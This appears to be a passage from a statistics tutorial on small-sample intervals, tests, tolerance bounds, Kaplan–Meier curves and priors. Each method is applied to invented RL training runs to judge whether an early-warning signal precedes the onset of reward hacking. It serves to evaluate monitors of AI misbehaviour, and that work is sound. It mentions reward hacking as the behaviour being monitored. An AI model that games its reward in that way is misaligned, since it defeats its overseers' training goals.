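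The Wilson interval contains every reliability *p* for which the observed proportion is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so it changes with *p*. If *p̂* is the observed proportion and *z* is 1.96, the limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With seven out of eight, the interval is centred on 75% and extends 22 points to either side. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, instead computes the standard error at *p̂* and centres the interval there. That gives 65% to 110%, which includes impossible values above 100%.

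The Wald interval isn't reliable in larger samples either. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that it covers a true proportion of 50% about 95% of the time with 17 observations, but only 92% of the time with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that gives 55% to 99% here.

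According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), the exact interval's coverage exceeds the nominal level for almost every true proportion. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends the exact interval only when being conservative is essential, and otherwise prefers the Wilson interval.

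The Wilson interval calls for caution in reliability claims, because a good warning signal has a reliability close to 100%, where the interval's coverage can fall well below 95%. With eight runs and a true reliability of 90%, the Wilson interval has 96% coverage and the exact interval 99.5%. If the true reliability is 98%, the Wilson interval's coverage falls to 85%, because its upper limit for seven out of eight is just below 98%. The exact interval still has 99% coverage (own calculations). Brown and colleagues describe modified Wilson and Jeffreys intervals that correct such drops near 0 and 1. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) proposes shortening the exact interval until its average coverage is 95% over the values that the researcher considers plausible. It found that this worked better than Wilson or Jeffreys for proportions near 0 or 1, although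 coverage may be poor if the true value is outside those the researcher considered plausible.

The percentile bootstrap gives 62.5% to 100% for seven out of eight, but 100% to 100% for both five out of five and eight out of eight. For eight out of eight, the exact interval starts at 63% and the Wilson interval at 68%.

### Two tests that disagree

The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07 for seven positive leads out of eight. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of the leads, gives 0.016.

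The signed-rank test ranks the leads by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative lead, −5, is also the smallest in size, so this sum is 1. If each lead were equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of its size, all 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and only two of them give a sum of 1 or less. Doubling 2/256 for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.016.

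This calculation assumes that the leads would be distributed symmetrically around zero if the signal were useless. The sign test assumes only that positive and negative leads would be equally likely. Symmetry is doubtful here, because one lead is 185 steps and the other seven are between −5 and 76.

An asymmetric distribution of leads can make a useless signal look good. Suppose a signal comes first in half of all runs and late in the other half, and every delay is shorter than its shortest early lead. With eight runs, it would pass the signed-rank test at the 5% level about 14% of the time (own calculation). A pass would correctly reflect the signal's positive average lead, but it would not show that the signal usually comes first.

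The signed-rank result also depends on how late the one late signal was. If the lead in run 2 had been −50 instead of −5, the signed-rank p-value would have risen to 0.08, but the sign test result would not have changed. The sign test is therefore the better choice for a claim about reliability. A one-sided sign test gives 0.035 for these runs, but researchers should use that figure only if they chose a one-sided test in advance.

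### The median and its interval

The median lead is 40.5 steps, halfway between 38 and 43. We can calculate an interval for the true median without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

Each lead has a 50% chance of falling below the true median. The true median can be below the second-shortest of the eight leads, 22 steps, only if at most one lead fell below the median, which has a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%. The probability that the true median is above the second-longest lead, 76 steps, is the same. The interval from 22 to 76 steps is therefore a 93% confidence interval for the true median.

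This is called an order-statistic interval because its limits are observed values chosen by rank. With eight runs, no such interval has exactly 95% coverage. The next wider interval extends from the shortest lead to the longest, −5 to 185 steps, and has 99% coverage. The full range reaches 95% coverage only with six or more runs (own calculation).

The interval for the median lead time agrees with the sign test. The interval with 93% coverage excludes zero, and the sign test's p-value is 7%. If the protocol required at least 95% coverage, the interval would include zero.

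### Four intervals for the mean

The mean lead is 57 steps, longer than the lead in five of the eight runs. The standard deviation is 57.3 steps and the standard error is 57.3/√8, or 20.3. With eight values, Student's t interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 9 to 105 steps.

Without run 8, the mean would drop to 39 and the interval would be 14 to 63 steps, while the median would fall only from 40.5 to 38. The median describes these runs better unless the total steps of warning matter.

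The percentile bootstrap interval for the mean is 26 to 99 steps, narrower than the t interval for the reasons given earlier. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes a simple correction, the expanded percentile interval, which takes its limits from farther out in the distribution of resampled means. For eight runs, it uses the 0.6th and 99.4th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, which widens the interval to 20 to 113 steps.

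The BCa method also changes the percentiles, but it calculates them from the data. One adjustment, *z*₀, depends on how many resampled means fall below the observed mean. Here about 53% do, which corresponds to a *z*₀ of 0.08. The other adjustment, the acceleration *a*, measures skew. If *d* is the difference between a lead and the mean,

*a* = Σ*d*³ / [6(Σ*d*²)^(3/2)] = 0.086.

The percentile for each limit is then

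Φ(*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*) / (1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*))),

where Φ converts a *z*-value into a probability and *z* is −1.96 or 1.96. For the upper limit, 2.04/(1 − 0.086 × 2.04) is 2.47, and adding 0.08 gives 2.55, or the 99.5th percentile. The lower limit moves to the 6.2nd percentile. Reading the resampled means at those points gives an interval of 31 to 114 steps.

The BCa interval is shifted to the right, as it should be for leads with a long right tail. But its lower limit is the highest of all these methods, which is a concern with only eight runs. Owen points out that BCa limits can never lie outside the range of the data, which restricts their coverage in small samples.

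The studentised bootstrap, also called the bootstrap t, calculates a t-value for each resample:

*t** = √*n* (resampled mean − observed mean) / resampled standard deviation.

The bootstrap-t method replaces the t table with a distribution computed from the data. It resamples the eight leads with replacement many times and, for each resample, divides the difference between the resample's mean and the observed mean by the resample's standard error. The middle 95% of these values lie between about −4.6 and 1.74. All standard deviations here use *n* rather than *n* − 1 as the divisor. The observed one is 53.6, which gives a standard error of 19.0. The upper limit uses the lower value and the lower limit uses the upper one, so the interval around the mean lead of 57 steps runs from 57 − 1.74 × 19.0 to 57 + 4.6 × 19.0, or about 24 to 144 steps.

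The long upper end comes from the 34% of resamples that leave out the lead of 185. These resamples have a low mean and a small standard deviation, so their t-values can be very negative. In effect, the method allows for the possibility that the eight real runs also left out some long leads.

| Method | Quantity | Interval in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistics (93%) | Median | 22 to 76 |
| Student's t | Mean | 9 to 105 |
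| Percentile bootstrap | Mean | 26 to 99 |
| Expanded percentile | Mean | 20 to 113 |
| BCa | Mean | 31 to 114 |
| Studentised bootstrap | Mean | 24 to 144 |

### Which of these to trust in small samples

The studentised bootstrap has the best record on skewed data. In Owen's simulations with ten values from an exponential distribution, it had 94% coverage, compared with only 90% for Student's t, but its intervals were about 40% longer on average. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), also by Owen, cites simulations in which the method had good coverage with 3 to 20 observations. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* found it the most accurate of seven intervals for exponential data, although BCa was not among them. The paper estimates that the studentised bootstrap needs about 100 observations, and Student's t about 5,000, to bring the error rate at each end within a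 tenth of its intended 2.5%.

Few intervals do better than Student's t on data without strong skew. Owen found it best by far on symmetric data with heavy tails. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared intervals for nine scores of how well software outlines structures in medical images. With ten observations, Student's t had better coverage than the percentile, basic and BCa bootstraps for all nine. The comparison did not include the studentised bootstrap.

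When data are severely skewed, intervals from nearly every method contain the true value less often than they should. Owen reports that none of the bootstrap methods in his earlier study got much above 90% coverage on lognormal data, even with 20 observations.

The studentised bootstrap can also fail when many leads are equal, which is likely if researchers evaluate the model only every 25 steps. If all leads in a resample are equal, its standard deviation is zero and its t-value is infinite. In Owen's simulations with small whole-number counts, some intervals were infinitely long even with 19 observations. He proposes giving every observation a random positive weight instead of leaving some out. With weights from a suitable beta distribution, the intervals are always finite. On the exponential data, they had 93% coverage and were only about 14% longer than Student's t intervals.

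For an early-warning claim, the lower limit matters more than the upper one. When data have a long right tail, most of the intervals in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* fail mainly because their upper limits are too low, while their lower limits are somewhat too cautious. So if the leads are skewed to the right, the t interval's lower limit of 9 steps is probably conservative. If the signal occasionally fires long after onset, the long tail is on the left and the lower limit is likely too high.

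### How short the next lead could be

An operator who needs 20 steps to stop a run would have had enough time in seven of the eight hacking runs, which gives an exact confidence interval of 47% to 99.7% for the share of hacking runs with enough time. An operator who needs 30 steps would have had enough time in six of the eight, with an interval of 35% to 97%.

A prediction bound instead covers the lead time of the next run. If all runs come from the same recipe, the next lead is equally likely to take any rank among the nine leads (the eight observed plus the new one). The chance that it will be shorter than all *n* observed leads is 1/(*n* + 1), or 11% here. The chance that it will be below 22 steps, the second-shortest lead, is 22%. Reducing the first chance to 5% would require 19 hacking runs (own calculation).

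The 11% is an average over all the sets of eight runs that the study could have produced. If a set contains no short leads, the true chance is higher. A tolerance bound accounts for this because it is chosen so that, with a given confidence, at least a given share of future leads lie above it. The shortest of *n* leads fails as a bound for 90% of future leads only if every observed lead is among the longest 90%. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ, so 95% confidence requires 29 runs, as in the earlier test for a reliability above 90%. With eight runs, the confidence is only 57%. At 95% confidence, the shortest of eight leads is a lower bound for only 69% of future leads (own calculations).

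The manual for the statistics program JMP gives the general rule, which also lets the bound be a lead longer than the shortest if there are enough runs. With 46 runs, for example, it can be the second-shortest lead (own calculation). Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for showing how much reinforcement learning runs vary. Unlike a confidence interval for a mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows, because it describes the runs themselves.

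Assuming a distribution makes it possible to calculate a tolerance bound from fewer runs. If leads were normally distributed, eight runs would give a lower bound of −91 steps for 90% of future leads. The bound is this low mainly because the lead of 185 steps inflates the standard deviation, even though a very long lead is no evidence that others will be very short.

cmstatr's *Extended Hanson-Koopmans* describes another method, which uses two of the ordered observations and doesn't require a particular distribution. It does assume that the negative logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is convex. This assumption excludes distributions with a small, separate group of very late signals (own calculation), the failure an operator would most want to know about.

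The bootstrap can't replace these bounds. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* warns that bootstrapping fails altogether for the largest value in a sample, and the same applies to the smallest. Here, 66% of resamples contain the lead of −5, so the resampled minimum is usually −5 and can never be lower.

### Runs that end before onset

Runs 9 and 10 ended without an onset, and removing them would bias the analysis. Suppose run 9 had continued and hacking had begun at step 600. Its lead would have been 390 steps, the longest in the data set, so leaving it out would make the average lead too short.

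A fixed limit on run length removes late onsets and therefore tends to remove long leads. If training had stopped at step 250 instead of 400, run 8 would also have had no onset, and the average lead would have been 39 steps instead of 57. Patterson and colleagues found a similar effect on Mountain Car, a task in which an agent has to drive a car out of a valley. Short limits on the length of practice episodes made an algorithm's average performance look better and its runs look more alike, because they cut off the worst episodes.

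Recording the last step as the onset causes other errors. Run 9 would get a lead of 190 steps, although the true lead must be longer if hacking ever begins. Run 10 would count as a missed warning even though no hacking occurred, and the signal's reliability would become eight out of ten.

A simple precaution is to calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about the missing onsets. If run 9 never hacks and run 10 later hacks without a warning, the signal comes first in seven out of nine runs, or 78%. If both later hack after a warning, it comes first in nine out of ten. These limits don't include sampling error, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the unfinished runs.

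The median lead is less sensitive. If run 9 eventually hacks, its lead will exceed 190 steps, and the median of the nine leads will be 43 regardless of run 9's exact lead.

### What a Kaplan–Meier curve does

For onset times, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs that have not yet begun to hack at each step. It uses each run for as long as researchers observed it. At every onset, the curve is multiplied by

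1 − (onsets at this step) / (runs still under observation and not yet hacking).

In the invented data, all ten runs are under observation at step 118, so the first onset lowers the curve from 100% to 90%. Each later onset lowers it by another ten points. The curve reaches 50% at step 190 and ends at 20%, because two runs have had no onset by step 400 and may or may not have one later.

So far this is simple counting, because both runs without an onset lasted the full 400 steps. The method becomes more useful when runs end at different times. Suppose a hardware fault had stopped run 10 at step 200. The curve is then at 50%, and runs 6, 7, 8 and 9 are still under observation. The onset in run 6 multiplies the curve by 3/4, that in run 7 by 2/3 and that in run 8 by 1/2, so it ends at 12.5%. Treating the stopped run as free of hacking until step 400 would have given 20%, and leaving it out would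 have given 11%.

The calculation assumes that a run stopped early would have been as likely to hack as the runs that continue. This is probably true of runs stopped by a hardware fault, but not of runs where training collapses, because a collapsed model may never hack. It is also untrue when researchers stop a run because its outputs look suspicious, since such a run is more likely to hack than the others. Those runs should be a separate category.

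The number of runs limits the curve's precision. At step 237, three of the ten invented runs had not yet hacked, and the Wilson interval for that 30% is 11% to 60%.

### Starting the clock at the alarm

An operator who has just received an alarm wants to know how soon hacking will begin. A Kaplan–Meier curve can estimate this too, but it has to start at the alarm instead of step 0.

In eight of the invented runs, the alarm came before any hacking. Run 2 counts toward the estimate of reliability but not the estimate of lead time, because its hacking began before the alarm. Hacking began 22 to 185 steps after the alarm in seven of the eight runs, and run 9 was still free of hacking when training ended, 190 steps after its alarm. The curve reaches 50% at 43 steps. All eight runs stayed free of hacking for at least 20 steps after the alarm, which gives an exact interval of 63% to 100% for the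 proportion of such runs that do so.

Measuring from step 0 would count time before the alarm went off as part of its effect. The seven runs with a timely alarm began to hack at step 200 on average, while run 2, which had none, began at step 143. This difference is not evidence that alarms delay hacking, because a run can have a timely alarm only if it hasn't begun to hack when the alarm goes off. Runs that hack early are therefore less likely to have one. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

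The same approach allows a comparison with elapsed training time, which is a harder baseline to beat than a coin toss. At each onset, we calculate the share of runs that had already given an alarm among those that had not yet hacked. This share was two out of ten at step 118, three out of nine at step 143, and six out of eight at step 164. If the alarm contained no information about which run would hack next, each share would be the probability that the run that hacked at that step had already given an alarm.

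The shares for the eight onsets add up to 4.7, so a useless alarm would have preceded about 4.7 of them, while the real alarm preceded seven. A useless alarm would do at least this well roughly 7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a coin toss in the one-sided sign test. The evidence that the signal does better than a coin toss is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds any information beyond the step count.

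This comparison is a version of the log-rank test in which a run changes groups when its alarm goes off. It also uses the two runs without an onset, which the sign test ignores. A Cox regression extends the test by estimating how much an alarm raises the rate of onset, and it can adjust for the current hack rate. With eight onsets, it can't reliably support more than one such variable.

### What a prior adds

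*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* advises that for the smallest samples, making additional assumptions may be better than resampling. A Bayesian analysis includes some of those assumptions as a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the runs.

A beta prior on reliability has the same effect as adding earlier runs to the data. A flat prior, which treats all reliabilities as equally plausible, adds one success and one miss. With seven successes in eight runs, it gives a 95% interval of 52% to 97%. For the same eight runs, a prior worth nine successes and one miss gives 71% to 99%, so the change of prior alone raises the lower limit by 19 points.

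This may be justified if the nine successes come from earlier tests of the same signal on a similar recipe, but not if they reflect the researchers' hopes for the signal. As Owen notes, the probabilities in a Bayesian interval are well calibrated only for people who share the prior. A study with few runs should therefore also show the result under at least one sceptical prior.

A prior is more useful when a study has several recipes with a few runs each. A hierarchical model treats the recipes as related and estimates both the spread between runs of one recipe, σ, and the spread between the true averages of different recipes, τ. For a recipe with *n* runs, the weight on its own average is

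*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*),

and the rest goes to the average over all recipes.

Suppose the average lead is 40 steps over all recipes and 70 steps in one recipe with three runs. If σ is 30 and τ is 15, *w* is 0.43 and the estimate for that recipe is 53 steps. With the same three runs, the estimate is 42 steps if τ is 5 and 60 steps if τ is 25 (own calculations).

The number of recipes limits how precisely we can estimate τ from the data. Even if we knew each recipe's true average, the upper end of the 95% interval for τ would be more than six times the estimate with three recipes and 1.8 times the estimate with ten (own calculations). With three recipes, the prior for τ therefore largely determines how much data from the other recipes influence each recipe's estimate, while with ten, the data play a much larger part in determining this.

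A model can also contain assumptions outside its priors. One that treats leads as normally distributed assigns little probability to a signal occasionally firing a hundred steps late. Researchers can add a separate failure rate for such runs, but eight runs without a failure barely constrain that rate. With a flat prior, its one-sided 95% upper bound is still 28% (own calculation).

### Matching the interval to the question

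Some of the numbers in the table follow from the calculations above. The figures of ten are judgements, consistent with Owen's use of ten observations as the boundary between small and very small samples. A hacking run is one that reaches onset.

| Question | Method | Smallest sensible number |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the signal come first? | Exact interval for a claim, Wilson for a description | 5 hacking runs to beat a coin toss (one-sided), 29 to show more than 90% |
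| What is the typical lead? | Order-statistic interval for the median | 6 hacking runs |
| What is the average lead? | Student's t, or the studentised bootstrap if leads are skewed and rarely tied | 10 hacking runs |
| How short could the next lead be? | Shortest lead as a prediction bound | 9 hacking runs for 90%, 19 for 95% |
| What lead will 90% of hacking runs exceed? | Shortest lead as a tolerance bound | 29 hacking runs for 95% confidence |
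| When does hacking begin, if some runs end first? | Kaplan–Meier curve from step 0 | 10 runs, including those without onset |
| How long after an alarm does hacking begin? | Kaplan–Meier curve from the alarm | 10 runs with an alarm before any onset |
| How does the lead vary between recipes? | Hierarchical model | 10 recipes with 2 or 3 hacking runs each |
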